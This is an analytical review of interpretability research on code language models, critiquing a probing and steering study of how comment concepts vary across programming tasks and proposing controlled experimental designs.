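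The two kinds of prompt produced different vectors. They shared only 7 of their 20 most effective heads in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, although in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much. If a study specifies repair with examples of fixed bugs but summarisation with a written instruction, an effect of the prompt format may look like a difference between the tasks.

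### Exchanging the text's states and the question's states

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares the role of a text's own hidden states with that of the states around it. It studies natural language and the effects of post-training, not code or changes of instruction. Laubrock asked models whether German textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI, then swapped hidden states between a base model and a copy given supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which is 0 when they don't separate the two kinds of text and negative when they rank the two in the wrong order.

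With the question after the text, the base version of the model Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, replacing the base model's states in the text with the fine-tuned model's left its score at 0.43, but replacing its states after the text lowered the score to −0.42. Replacing the fine-tuned model's states after the text with the base model's raised its score to 0.41, while replacing its states in the text left the score near zero, at −0.11. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

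Laubrock then put the question before the text, so that the text's states could depend on it. Only the answer cue, "Antwort:" ("Answer:"), remained after the text. The table gives d′ after an exchange at layer 16.

| Model receiving the states | No exchange | Text | Question before the text | Answer cue | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
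| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.43 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.08 |

Exchanging the text states changed d′ by at most 0.12, even though the model had read the question before the text. The answer cue had a larger effect in every row. But by layer 16, information from the text has already reached the cue through the lower layers, so the text states may still have mattered despite their small effect. When the question came after the text, the text states carried part of the difference in Apertus at layers 2 to 12, but not in OLMo 2.

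Laubrock got a different result on a second task, which asked whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. When the statement came before the question, fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's d′ from −0.36 to 2.99. Patching only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 raised the base model's d′ to 2.14, which recovered about 75 per cent of the improvement. These states could not depend on the question, which came later, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encoded negated statements in general.

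The same method could test whether an instruction changes how a model encodes code. Researchers would use a single model, put the instruction first, and replace the code-token states in a repair run with those from a summary run. Replacing them at every layer would stop later tokens from attending to the original states in lower layers. If the model still fixed `best = 0` as reliably as before, its repair would not depend on a repair-specific encoding of the function.

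## Does the comment concept respond to the task when the code stays the same?

In a study presented in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, Imani and colleagues gave three models the same Java code under ten task instructions. The concept score for comments changed with the instruction. Scores tended to be high for summarisation and low for completion, but the order of the tasks varied between models and between kinds of comment.

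The experiment followed steering tests on three tasks, each with its own code. Comments suit experiments like these because deleting them does not change what the program does.

### Three models from one family

All three models have about 32 billion parameters and belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes as decoder-only transformers.

- The generic model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained to follow instructions of all kinds.
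- The code model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, explain that the Coder models had further pretraining on more than 5 trillion tokens, about 70 per cent of them code.
- The reasoning model is QwQ-32B, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model card for Qwen's *QwQ-32B* lists Qwen2.5-32B as its base and supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as its later training. Alibaba (2025) credits the reinforcement learning with improving its mathematics and coding.

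Each model has 64 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 5,120 numbers. The models share an architecture, so differences between them come from their training. Their weights differ, so each needs its own probes. The code model ranked fourth on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when Imani and colleagues chose it in late 2024. All three are now far behind the best models.

The researchers used 4-bit versions of the models because they had one graphics card with 48 GB of memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 32.5 billion weights take up 65 GB, compared with about 16 GB at 4 bits. The models were compressed with activation-aware weight quantisation, which *AWQ* (2023) introduced. Rounding every weight to 4 bits introduces errors, and some weights matter much more than others. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) explains that the method uses the size of a layer's inputs to find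 the important weights, then rescales those channels so that rounding does less damage. Protecting 1 per cent of the weights removes much of the error, but the hidden states still differ slightly from those of the full models.

### Four concepts and their probes

Imani and colleagues defined four concepts: any comment, and three types of comment. This corrected version of `largest` contains all three types.

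```java
/*
 * Returns the largest value in the array.
 * The array must not be empty.
 */
static int largest(int[] values) {
    // Start from the first element,
    // because every value may be negative.
    int best = values[0];
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v > best) {
            best = v; // new largest value
        }
    }
    return best;
}
```

The block at the top counts as a Javadoc because the study included any comment between `/*` and `*/` that spans several lines, although in Java a Javadoc must start with `/**`. The two consecutive lines starting with `//` are a multiline comment, and the note after `best = v;` is an inline comment. The original version of `largest` has only an inline comment, the single line above the function.

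To train the probes, the researchers downloaded the Apache Software Foundation's ten most-starred repositories and kept the Java files. For each file with a given type of comment, they made a second version without those comments. This produced 69,610 pairs for comments of any type, 34,476 for Javadocs, 25,564 for inline comments and 9,327 for multiline comments.

They used a small sample of these, about 750 pairs per concept. Half of the sample formed a fixed test set, and the training set grew from seven or eight pairs to all of the other half. At each of the 64 layers, they trained a logistic regression, the linear classifier behind the concept score, on the last-token state to tell the two versions apart. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The accuracies below are medians over the layers.

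| Concept | Training pairs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any comment, reasoning model | 7 or 8 | 97% |
| Any comment, all three models | 15 | above 90% |
| Javadoc, code model | 76 | 96% |
| Multiline | 7 or 8 | 63% |
| Multiline | about 375 | 84% |
| Inline | 7 or 8 | 52% |
| Inline | about 375 | 84% |

A last-token state therefore clearly encodes whether the preceding file contained comments, even when the last comment was many lines earlier. Javadocs are easier to detect than the other types. Imani and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to documentation that is rich in meaning. Length may be a simpler explanation, since removing every Javadoc from a file usually deletes far more text than removing a few short notes.

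High accuracy from a few examples is good evidence that the comment direction is prominent in the hidden states. The inline and multiline probes are less reliable. A median accuracy of 84 per cent means that the probe was wrong on at least about one file in six at half the layers.

### Ten instructions for the same snippets

For the task comparison, the researchers pooled commented Java code from the three benchmarks used in their steering tests. The samples contain 405 snippets with any type of comment, 351 with inline comments, 239 with Javadocs and 130 with multiline comments. Most came from the completion benchmark, which supplied 281 of the 405 and 227 of the 239 with Javadocs. That benchmark consists of unfinished code, so the pool is closer to ordinary completion prompts than a set of whole functions would be.

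The researchers drew the ten tasks from a survey of 191 software engineering benchmarks, choosing ones whose main input is source code: summarisation, translation, test generation, completion, fault localisation, program repair, vulnerability detection, code review, refactoring and documentation. Each task had one short instruction, with no examples or guidance. The repair instruction began "Fix the bug in the following code snippet". The researchers wanted the prompts to differ only in the task, and they cited earlier work in which rewording a prompt had little effect on a model's behaviour.

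Snippets did not have to contain a bug to be selected, so the repair scores show the effect of a request for repair, whether or not there was anything to fix. The experiment measured only how the models processed the prompts and did not score any summaries or repairs.

For every prompt, the researchers took the last-token state at each layer and applied that layer's probe. They then averaged the resulting concept scores. For a task with n snippets,

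mean score = (1 / 64n) Σ P(i, l), with the sum over snippets i = 1, …, n and layers l = 1, …, 64

where P(i, l) is the probability that the layer-l probe gives for snippet i. For any comment, one mean summarises 405 × 64 = 25,920 probabilities. A mean of 0.58 could come from a score of 0.58 at every layer, or from scores near 1 at 37 layers and near 0 at the other 27, so the means cannot show where in the network the tasks diverge.

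### The scores

The table gives the means for four of the tasks, then the tasks with the highest and lowest mean among all ten. The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the published scores.

| Concept and model | Summarisation | Review | Repair | Completion | Highest of ten | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any comment, code | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | Review | Completion |
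| Any comment, generic | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.43 | Vulnerability detection (0.53) | Summarisation |
| Any comment, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Review | Completion, test generation |
| Inline, code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.44 | Summarisation | Fault localisation, vulnerability detection (0.36) |
| Inline, generic | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.49 | Review | Completion |
| Inline, reasoning | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | Summarisation | Completion |
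| Javadoc, code | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Documentation (0.86) | Vulnerability detection (0.33) |
| Javadoc, generic | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.47 | Fault localisation (0.51) | Translation (0.39) |
| Javadoc, reasoning | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Summarisation | Test generation, translation (0.34) |
| Multiline, code | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 | Test generation (0.61) | Completion |
| Multiline, generic | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.25 | Summarisation | Completion |
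| Multiline, reasoning | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Summarisation | Repair |
| **Average** | **0.58** | **0.56** | **0.44** | **0.42** | | |

Summarisation scores higher than completion in 11 of the 12 rows, often by a large margin. In the code model, for example, the inline score is 0.79 under the summary instruction and 0.44 under the completion instruction. The snippets were the same, so the instruction must account for the difference.

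Imani and colleagues write in their abstract that summarisation "consistently triggered the strongest activation of comment concepts" and that completion had the weakest. Their table supports a more modest claim, with summarisation highest in 5 of 12 rows and completion lowest in 6, including one tie at two decimal places. Both counts are still well above chance, since each of the ten tasks would be highest in about one row and lowest in about one if the task made no difference. But the rows are not independent tests, because they share models and much of the same code.

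The abstract's wording fits the general comment concept least well. Summarisation never scores highest on this concept. Its score of 0.25 in the generic model is the lowest of all ten tasks, and its 0.70 in the code model is the second lowest. Averaged over the three models, summarisation scores 0.53, below completion at 0.55 and every other task. Its high overall average comes from the three specific comment types, above all multiline comments, where it averages 0.54 and completion 0.24. In the generic model, the summary instruction gives a multiline score of 0.55 but a general score of 0.25. This is odd, because the general concept covers all three types, so one might expect its score to rise with theirs.

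Code review has nearly the same average as summarisation and scores higher in 5 of the 12 rows. Its average over the four concepts is higher than summarisation's in both the code model and the generic model. Later in the paper, Imani and colleagues say the two tasks have the strongest activation, which describes the results better than the abstract does.

Repair scores are close to completion scores. Repair is higher in 7 rows and lower in 5, and the averages differ by 0.02, which is too small to interpret because the published means have no measure of spread. Repair also has the lowest single score of the experiment, 0.16 for multiline comments in the reasoning model. The paper's conclusion describes completion as showing "minimal sensitivity" to comments, but completion's scores range from 0.20 to 0.67, and almost the same description would apply to repair.

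### Is there a pattern in the tasks?

Summarisation and review, which produce mostly prose, and completion and repair, which produce mostly code, fit the idea that comments matter more when the model has to answer in natural language. The other six tasks don't fit it well. Test generation, which produces code, has the third-highest average at 0.52. Vulnerability detection and translation both average 0.49, although vulnerability detection usually ends in an explanation and translation in a program. Documentation, whose purpose is to write comments, averages only 0.47, just above refactoring at 0.46 and fault localisation at 0.45.

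Documentation has the highest score in the experiment, 0.86 for Javadocs in the code model. That makes sense, because documenting Java code largely means writing Javadocs. But in the generic and reasoning models, documentation ranks only seventh and eighth of the ten tasks on the same concept.

The models respond similarly to the task for multiline comments, but the code model differs from the other two for Javadocs. For multiline comments, the correlation between two models' scores over the ten tasks ranges from 0.61 to 0.84. For Javadocs, it is 0.80 between the generic and reasoning models, but the code model's correlation is −0.11 with the generic model and −0.16 with the reasoning model. On fault localisation, for example, the generic model has its highest Javadoc score and the code model has its second lowest. A tool builder who measured the task's effect on Javadocs in the generic model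 would learn almost nothing about that effect in the code model, even though the two share an architecture.

Imani and colleagues conclude that task framing "modulates the cognitive pathways LLMs use" even when the code is identical. The scores show only that information at the end of the prompt depends on the task. The experiment did not test which components of the model produce this difference, and a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model relies more on the comments.

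### Advice for prompts and tools

The researchers draw practical advice from the scores and the steering tests. They suggest that knowing which tasks activate a concept could guide the design of prompts and training data. Tools should adapt their use of comments to both the task and the model, giving a generic model short inline comments and a code model fuller documentation. A tool could also rewrite comments into the type that suits the model before passing the code on. Programmers should write a mixture of comment types, since they cannot predict which will help a given model.

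The scores give some support to the advice to adapt to the model. Across the ten tasks, the generic model averages 0.60 for inline comments, 0.46 for Javadocs and 0.38 for multiline comments. But Imani and colleagues did not convert comments from one type to another and check whether the answers improved, so the proposed rewriting tool is still untested.

Using the scores to decide which tasks need comments would be riskier, because repair has some of the lowest scores, yet comments can help a model repair code. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026) fine-tuned two small models on Java bug fixes, with and without comments, and counted how often each reproduced the developers' fix exactly.

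| Model | No comments | Comments at test time only | Comments in training and at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) | 3.26% | 3.73% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) | 5.57% | 7.90% | 12.77% |

Ordinary comments would probably help less than these did. GPT-3.5 wrote these comments from the fixed version of each method, so they may have contained part of the answer. But comments can help more generally because, as Vitale and colleagues point out, the same line of code can be correct or faulty depending on what the programmer intended, and a comment may be the only record of that intention. A tool that removed comments from repair prompts because of a low concept score would delete that record, as it would for the faulty `largest`.

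The reverse can happen in a task that resembles summarisation. *Context Conquers Parameters* (2024), an earlier paper by the three researchers behind the ten-task study, concerns commit messages, which describe a change to a program. Removing the documentation from the affected methods and classes raised the messages' BLEU score from 10.54 to 14.12. A commit message is not quite a code summary, but the result suggests that comments can hurt a model's performance on a task where the comment concept would probably score high.

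Whether a comment helps also depends on whether it is correct. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that all four models they tested often followed a misleading comment or name over the code, and gave fewer correct answers as a result. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) started weaker models' answers to code generation problems with comments that stronger models had written, then measured how often the first attempt passed the tests. Comments from correct solutions raised this pass rate by 17.2 per cent on average, comments from failed solutions gave no reliable gain, and comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 per cent.

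The probes in the ten-task study learned to detect whether a comment was present, but their training pairs did not train them to distinguish correct comments from wrong ones. A tool that prepares `largest` for repair will therefore probably help more by checking that the comment matches the intended behaviour than by turning it into a Javadoc.

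## Does a higher concept score mean that the concept is more active?

A higher concept score does not necessarily mean that the concept is more active, because an instruction can raise the score of all code, commented or not. Imani and colleagues compared the ten tasks using commented code only, so their results show that the instruction changes the last-token state, but not that the models represent comments more strongly under one instruction than another.

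### An instruction can raise every score at once

The concept score is the sigmoid of w·e + b, a number called the logit. Suppose that an instruction adds the same vector δ to the last-token state of every snippet. The logit becomes

w·(e + δ) + b = (w·e + b) + w·δ

Every logit then changes by the same amount, w·δ, whether or not the snippet has a comment.

In this invented example, the function `largest` has a logit of 1 with its comment and −1 without it. The scores are in brackets.

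| Prompt | With comment | Without comment | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 1 (0.73) | −1 (0.27) | 2 |
| Instruction A | 2 (0.88) | 0 (0.50) | 2 |
| Instruction B | 2 (0.88) | −2 (0.12) | 4 |

Both instructions raise the commented function's score from 0.73 to 0.88, so a study that measures only that version can't distinguish their effects. Instruction A adds 1 to every logit, which makes the commented and uncommented versions no easier to tell apart than before, whereas Instruction B moves them further apart.

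The comparison should also use logits rather than scores, because the sigmoid flattens towards 0 and 1. Under instruction A, this flattening alone shrinks the gap between the two scores from 0.46 to 0.38.

Such an offset could produce even the large differences between tasks. If every snippet and layer had the same logit, an offset of about 1.6 would raise the code model's inline score from 0.44 (completion) to 0.79 (summarisation).

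Some of the scores are hard to explain without an offset. For each concept, Imani and colleagues selected snippets in which a comment-detection tool had found that type of comment. Yet under the repair instruction, the reasoning model's mean score for multiline comments was 0.16. With a mean that low, at most 32 per cent of the scores can reach 0.5, so the probes classified the snippet as having no multiline comment at least 68 per cent of the time. On the Apache test files, by contrast, the probes' median accuracy was at least 84 per cent for every concept and model.

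A few snippets may have had no comment. For the completion benchmark, the researchers also kept examples where the comment was only in code retrieved from other files, and the ten-task prompts may have left that code out. But missing comments can't explain the low repair score, because the same snippets averaged 0.51 under the summary instruction.

An offset could still be a real effect of the task. If later layers use the comment direction much as the probe does, a summary instruction might make the model process all code somewhat as if it had comments. That would differ from making the model more sensitive to comments that are actually present.

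### Probe scores on unfamiliar inputs

The comment probes were trained on Apache files without any instruction, whereas the ten-task prompts included an instruction and contained mostly unfinished code. The probes' inputs therefore differed systematically from their training data (a distribution shift). The change in code affects all ten tasks equally, but the effect of adding an instruction differs between tasks.

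*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how much scores can shift between datasets. Tsatsos trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones containing equally alarming words. A cut-off that caught 90 per cent of the harmful requests in the original dataset caught only 19 to 34 per cent in a second one, because harmful requests there had lower scores. The ranking also got worse, but by less. The AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84.

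A shift can also change the direction that carries the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They often failed on new kinds of task, but probes trained separately on each kind still worked, so the information was still present and only its relationship to the hidden states had changed. The form of the input can matter too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

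Probes sometimes keep working in new conditions. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. It did so in all six models, with an average advantage of 0.10. Tsatsos also applied probes unchanged to later versions of the same models, including Imani and colleagues' generic model, compressed to 4 bits by a different method. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the original dataset changed by less than 0.03.

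The comment probes may therefore still rank commented code above uncommented code under every instruction, but a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing under each.

### What control tasks can rule out

A control task tests whether a probe could have done well without the property it is supposed to detect. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes that identify parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label, so that a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. The redundancy study of CodeBERT later assigned labels in the same way.

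Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model, because that probe can memorise nearly everything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In the language model ELMo, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

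*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnatural. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

The comment probes would probably pass a control task. Their largest training set had about 750 states of 5,120 numbers each, so a linear classifier could fit almost any labels, even random ones. But Imani and colleagues tested the probes on other files, where memorised labels would give only about 50 per cent accuracy. The high accuracy on those files is good evidence that the states carry information about comments. It isn't evidence about offsets, because none of the files had an instruction.

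A control that accounts for the prompt would be more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. For comments, researchers could shuffle the labels within each instruction to check whether a probe had learned to recognise instructions instead.

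### Other reasons for a difference between tasks

The instruction's wording may affect the score directly. An instruction to document code probably mentions documentation or comments, and the last-token state can reflect those words even if the code has no comment.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much misleading wording affects probes. They trained probes on four models to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes an external system. The probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of 920 ordinary requests, but for only 58.2 to 62.3 per cent of 220 requests with misleading wording. One such request asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed. The title suggests that live stock data is needed, but the request already gave the number.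 Classifiers that used only the text fell from 83–86 per cent to 36–39 per cent, so the probes used more than surface wording, though misleading wording still made them much less accurate.

The text the model is about to write could have a similar effect. Files with comments contain more English, so the comment direction may partly reflect how likely English is to come next. A summary instruction would then raise the score because the answer will be in English. This would fit the high scores for summarisation and code review, but not the pattern across all ten tasks.

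The experiment used one wording per task, so it can't separate the effect of asking for a repair from the effect of the particular wording. In the spelling experiments described earlier, even a trivial change to the text before a word raised probe accuracy.

A chat template would end the prompt with a marker token instead of code. The paper doesn't mention a template, but says that the prompts went through the same procedure as the probes' training files. If only the prompts had a template, the mismatch would affect every task, though its size could vary with the instruction.

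Averaging over all 64 layers can also make the score differ between instructions when the concept has not changed. Suppose that reliable probes at 48 layers give 0.9 under both instructions, while weak probes at the other 16 give 0.5 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The mean falls from 0.8 to 0.7, although the reliable probes show no change.

The published means have no error bars, but chance in the choice of snippets can't explain the largest gaps. A score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so with 130 independent snippets, the standard error of a mean is at most about 0.044. In the code model, multiline scores were 0.56 for summarisation and 0.26 for completion, a gap of 0.30. But this calculation covers only variation between snippets. The study used one wording per task, so it can't estimate variation between wordings, and more snippets would not change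 that.

### How the researchers address these problems

Imani and colleagues discuss several threats to their results. Their strongest reply is that all ten tasks used the same snippets. They also answer the concern about overfitting reasonably well, by training on separate Apache files and testing several sizes of training set. They defend their use of a linear probe by citing earlier work and their own high accuracies, and this defence is convincing for files without instructions.

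Their reply about wording is weaker because the studies they cite measured how rephrasing affects models' behaviour. A phrase can shift a probe's logit without changing the model's answer.

The steering experiments avoided the problem of weak layers by skipping those with low probe accuracy, but the paper describes no such filter for the comparison of tasks. The researchers acknowledge that results from one model family may not apply to others, such as Llama. Testing steering on several tasks broadens their evidence, but doesn't extend it to other families. They don't discuss offsets, instruction words that refer to comments, or variation between wordings.

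### Information that the model may not use

Even if an instruction made comments easier for a probe to detect, the model might not be able to use the extra information. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can read with what the model itself can decode. They gave models short Python programs whose output was a single digit. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the correct digit from the last-token state. They also patched that state into a run containing the question but not the code, then let the remaining layers produce an answer.

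In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could decode it, or about 38 per cent of the network's depth. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24 to 42 per cent. These averages include only programs on which both methods eventually succeeded.

Chen and colleagues compared programs that used a loop with equivalent programs with every step written out. The probe found the answer at similar depths in both. But when the probe succeeded, the answer never passed both tests at the same layer in about 45 per cent of the written-out programs, compared with 33 per cent of the loops. Similar probe results therefore did not mean that the model could use the information equally well.

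Choo and colleagues also gave the models four examples in a prompt and asked them to classify the ordinary requests in words. The models' answers were 25 to 38 percentage points less accurate than the probes. The comparison favours the probes, which had 1,600 training examples, but it again shows that a probe can read information that is missing from a model's answers.

### Differences that only pairs reveal

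A concept can also look weaker than it is when researchers score each snippet separately. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight code models using 1,618 pairs of C code, each containing a vulnerable version and its fix. At each layer, they averaged the states for each kind of code and took the direction from the secure average to the vulnerable one. Over most of the network, the vulnerable version was further along this direction than its fix in 87 to 88 per cent of held-out pairs. When a probe classified snippets without their partners, its best AUC was 0.648, where guessing would give 0.5.

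Suppose one program scores 3.2 before its fix and 3.0 afterwards, while another scores 1.2 and 1.0. The vulnerable version correctly scores higher in both pairs, but no cut-off separates the vulnerable versions from the fixed ones, because scores differ more between programs than between versions of the same program. In a varied set of snippets, scores for comments could also differ more between snippets than between commented and uncommented versions of the same snippet. The ten-task study had no uncommented versions to compare.

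Paired data needs its own controls. Melo and colleagues kept both versions of each pair together when splitting the data for training and testing, because a probe tested on one version could otherwise benefit from having been trained on the other. Vulnerable code was 20 per cent longer on average, but removing the effect of length left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.64 to 0.66. The researchers couldn't rule out that the direction partly reflects code changes in general, because they had no comparable pairs from other edits, such as refactoring.

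### A design that separates the explanations

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) has a useful experimental design. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, but the test questions also had a distinctive format. Devbunova used both kinds of prompt in both formats. A probe trained in the usual way classified 94.5 per cent of ordinary requests in test format as tests. Training on all four combinations reduced this error to 7.2 per cent. The combinations came partly from different datasets, so the second probe may have learned to recognise some of the sources, but the first result clearly shows that the original probe relied on format.

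An equivalent experiment on comments would run every snippet with and without its comments under every task instruction. Each task would have several wordings, some without words related to comments. Other prompts would contain a neutral opening or an irrelevant instruction with the same number of tokens. To control for code length, researchers could also replace some comments with unused code of equal length. With 405 snippets, ten tasks and five wordings, the main comparison would need 40,500 prompts per model, but the model would only have to process them, not generate answers.

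For each task t, the researchers would calculate

D(t) = average of [logit with comments − logit without comments]

An offset that affects both versions equally cancels out. In the first example, D is 2 for instruction A and 4 for instruction B. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction. Even without any code, their question made some digits more likely than others, with the most likely digit typically about 15 times as probable as the least likely. They therefore subtracted the logits for the question alone from the logits of the patched run.

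D could also grow because an instruction stretches all the logits, including random variation between snippets. The researchers should therefore report how well the probe separates the two versions, using d′, which is D divided by the spread of the logits within each group. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then as Tsatsos explains,

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 1, instruction A leaves d′ at 2 and the AUC at about 0.92, the same as for the code alone.

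Finally, the researchers would train a separate probe for each task and test it on new snippets and wordings. They should compare the tasks using AUC, because logits from separately trained probes have different scales. They should report results for both kinds of probe by layer, with error bars that show variation across snippets and across wordings.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
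| Scores differ between tasks, but D and AUC do not | The instruction shifts all code along the comment direction |
| The original probe gets worse on one task, but a probe trained on that task works well | The task changes the direction that encodes comments |
| Probes trained on each task differ in AUC | Comments are easier to read under some tasks |
| Wordings of one task differ as much as different tasks do | The wording matters more than the task |
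| Irrelevant instructions have the same effect | Any text before the code has this effect |

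## Does changing a concept inside the model affect each task differently?

When Imani and colleagues suppressed the comment concepts inside three models, code translation mostly improved, while code completion and code refinement mostly got worse. These results do not establish that the task caused the difference, because each task used different code and a different measure of success, and some of the largest effects come from two or three programs. The researchers also did not check whether a push in a random direction would have had the same effect.

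### How the steering works

The experiments used the same models and comment probes as the comparison of ten tasks. In the suppression runs, the prompt contained commented code and the researchers steered against the comment concept. In the activation runs, they deleted the comments from the prompt and steered towards the concept. They compared each steered run with an unsteered run on the same prompt, so the prompt text can't explain any change in the answer.

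The algorithm goes through the 64 layers in order:

1. If the layer's probe had a test accuracy below 0.84, leave the layer alone.
2. Otherwise, take the state e at this layer, which already includes the effects of changes at lower layers, and calculate its concept score.
3. For suppression, if the score is above 0.01, move the state against the CAV until the score is 0.01. For activation, if the score is below 0.99, move the state along the CAV until the score is 0.99.

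The move is the smallest one that reaches the target. Because the probe is linear, a step of length ε along the CAV changes the logit by ε‖w‖, so

ε = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − (w·e + b)) / ‖w‖

where p is the target score. A negative ε means a step against the CAV.

In the toy example from the first section, the commented function had the state (1.5, 0.5) and a logit of 1.5, and ‖w‖ was about 2.24. For a target of 0.01, the logarithm is about −4.6, so ε is about −2.7 and the state moves to (−0.94, 1.72). Deleting the comment from the prompt lowered the score only to 0.27. Suppression therefore moves the state well past that of an ordinary uncommented function. The same could happen in the real models wherever uncommented code scores well above 0.01.

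The threshold of 0.84 is the lowest median probe accuracy for any concept in any model, so at least half of the layers qualify for every concept. Imani and colleagues chose it because a stricter threshold, such as 0.90, could have left some concepts with far fewer layers to steer than others. But concepts that are easier to detect probably still qualify at more layers and so receive more steering in total, which makes it risky to compare the effects of concepts such as Javadocs and inline comments.

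### Results on three tasks

For translation, the models rewrote 43 Java programs in other languages, and the researchers checked whether the translated programs produced the right output. The main results are for translation into Python. For completion, the models continued 281 pieces of unfinished code, and the researchers measured how often the completion matched the original exactly and how often it used the same identifiers in the same order. For refinement, the models revised 81 snippets in response to a reviewer's comment, and the researchers compared the output with the developer's revision, mainly using BLEU.

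The table gives the results for the general comment concept. The counts for translation and completion are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task and measure | Model | Commented code | Concept suppressed | Comments deleted | Deleted, concept activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, correct out of 43 | Code | 22 | 23 | 20 | 26 |
| | Generic | 17 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| | Reasoning | 33 | 37 | 36 | 30 |
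| Completion, same identifiers, out of 281 | Code | 91 | 87 | 87 | 81 |
| | Generic | 88 | 86 | 82 | 79 |
| | Reasoning | 78 | 69 | 66 | 66 |
| Refinement, BLEU | Code | 70.5 | 45.9 | 57.5 | 44.8 |
| | Generic | 82.8 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| | Reasoning | 72.9 | 8.3 | 59.8 | 7.0 |

Suppressing the three specific comment types produces much the same pattern. Across all concepts and models, suppression improved translation in 10 of 12 comparisons and hurt it in one. It lowered scores on the two completion measures in 18 of 24 comparisons and raised them in three. In refinement, it lowered BLEU in all nine comparisons.

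Activation gave less consistent results. Activating any of the concepts improved translation in the code and generic models, but only the Javadocs concept helped in the reasoning model. In completion, activating any concept lowered the code model's scores, while the generic model produced slightly more exact matches but fewer completions with the right identifiers. The largest completion gain came from activating the multiline concept in the reasoning model, which raised the number of completions with the right identifiers from 66 to 78.

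Imani and colleagues also tell developers that suppressing Javadocs improved the generic model's completions but made its refinements worse. However, the model's exact matches in completion stayed the same, and the refinement sample contained no Javadocs.

### What the headline percentages count

The paper's abstract reports effects ranging from −90 to +67 per cent. These are relative changes (the change in the score divided by the original score), so a small change can be a large percentage if the original score was low.

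The gain of 67 per cent comes from suppressing Javadocs in the generic model during translation. Of the twelve programs with Javadocs, the model translated 3 correctly without steering and 5 with it. The same intervention raised the number from 8 to 11 in the reasoning model, which is three more programs but a gain of only 37.5 per cent. In the code model, the number fell from 8 to 7. The generic model's two extra successes are weak evidence that steering helps. If steering changed the result for only two programs, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, both would get better a quarter of the time.

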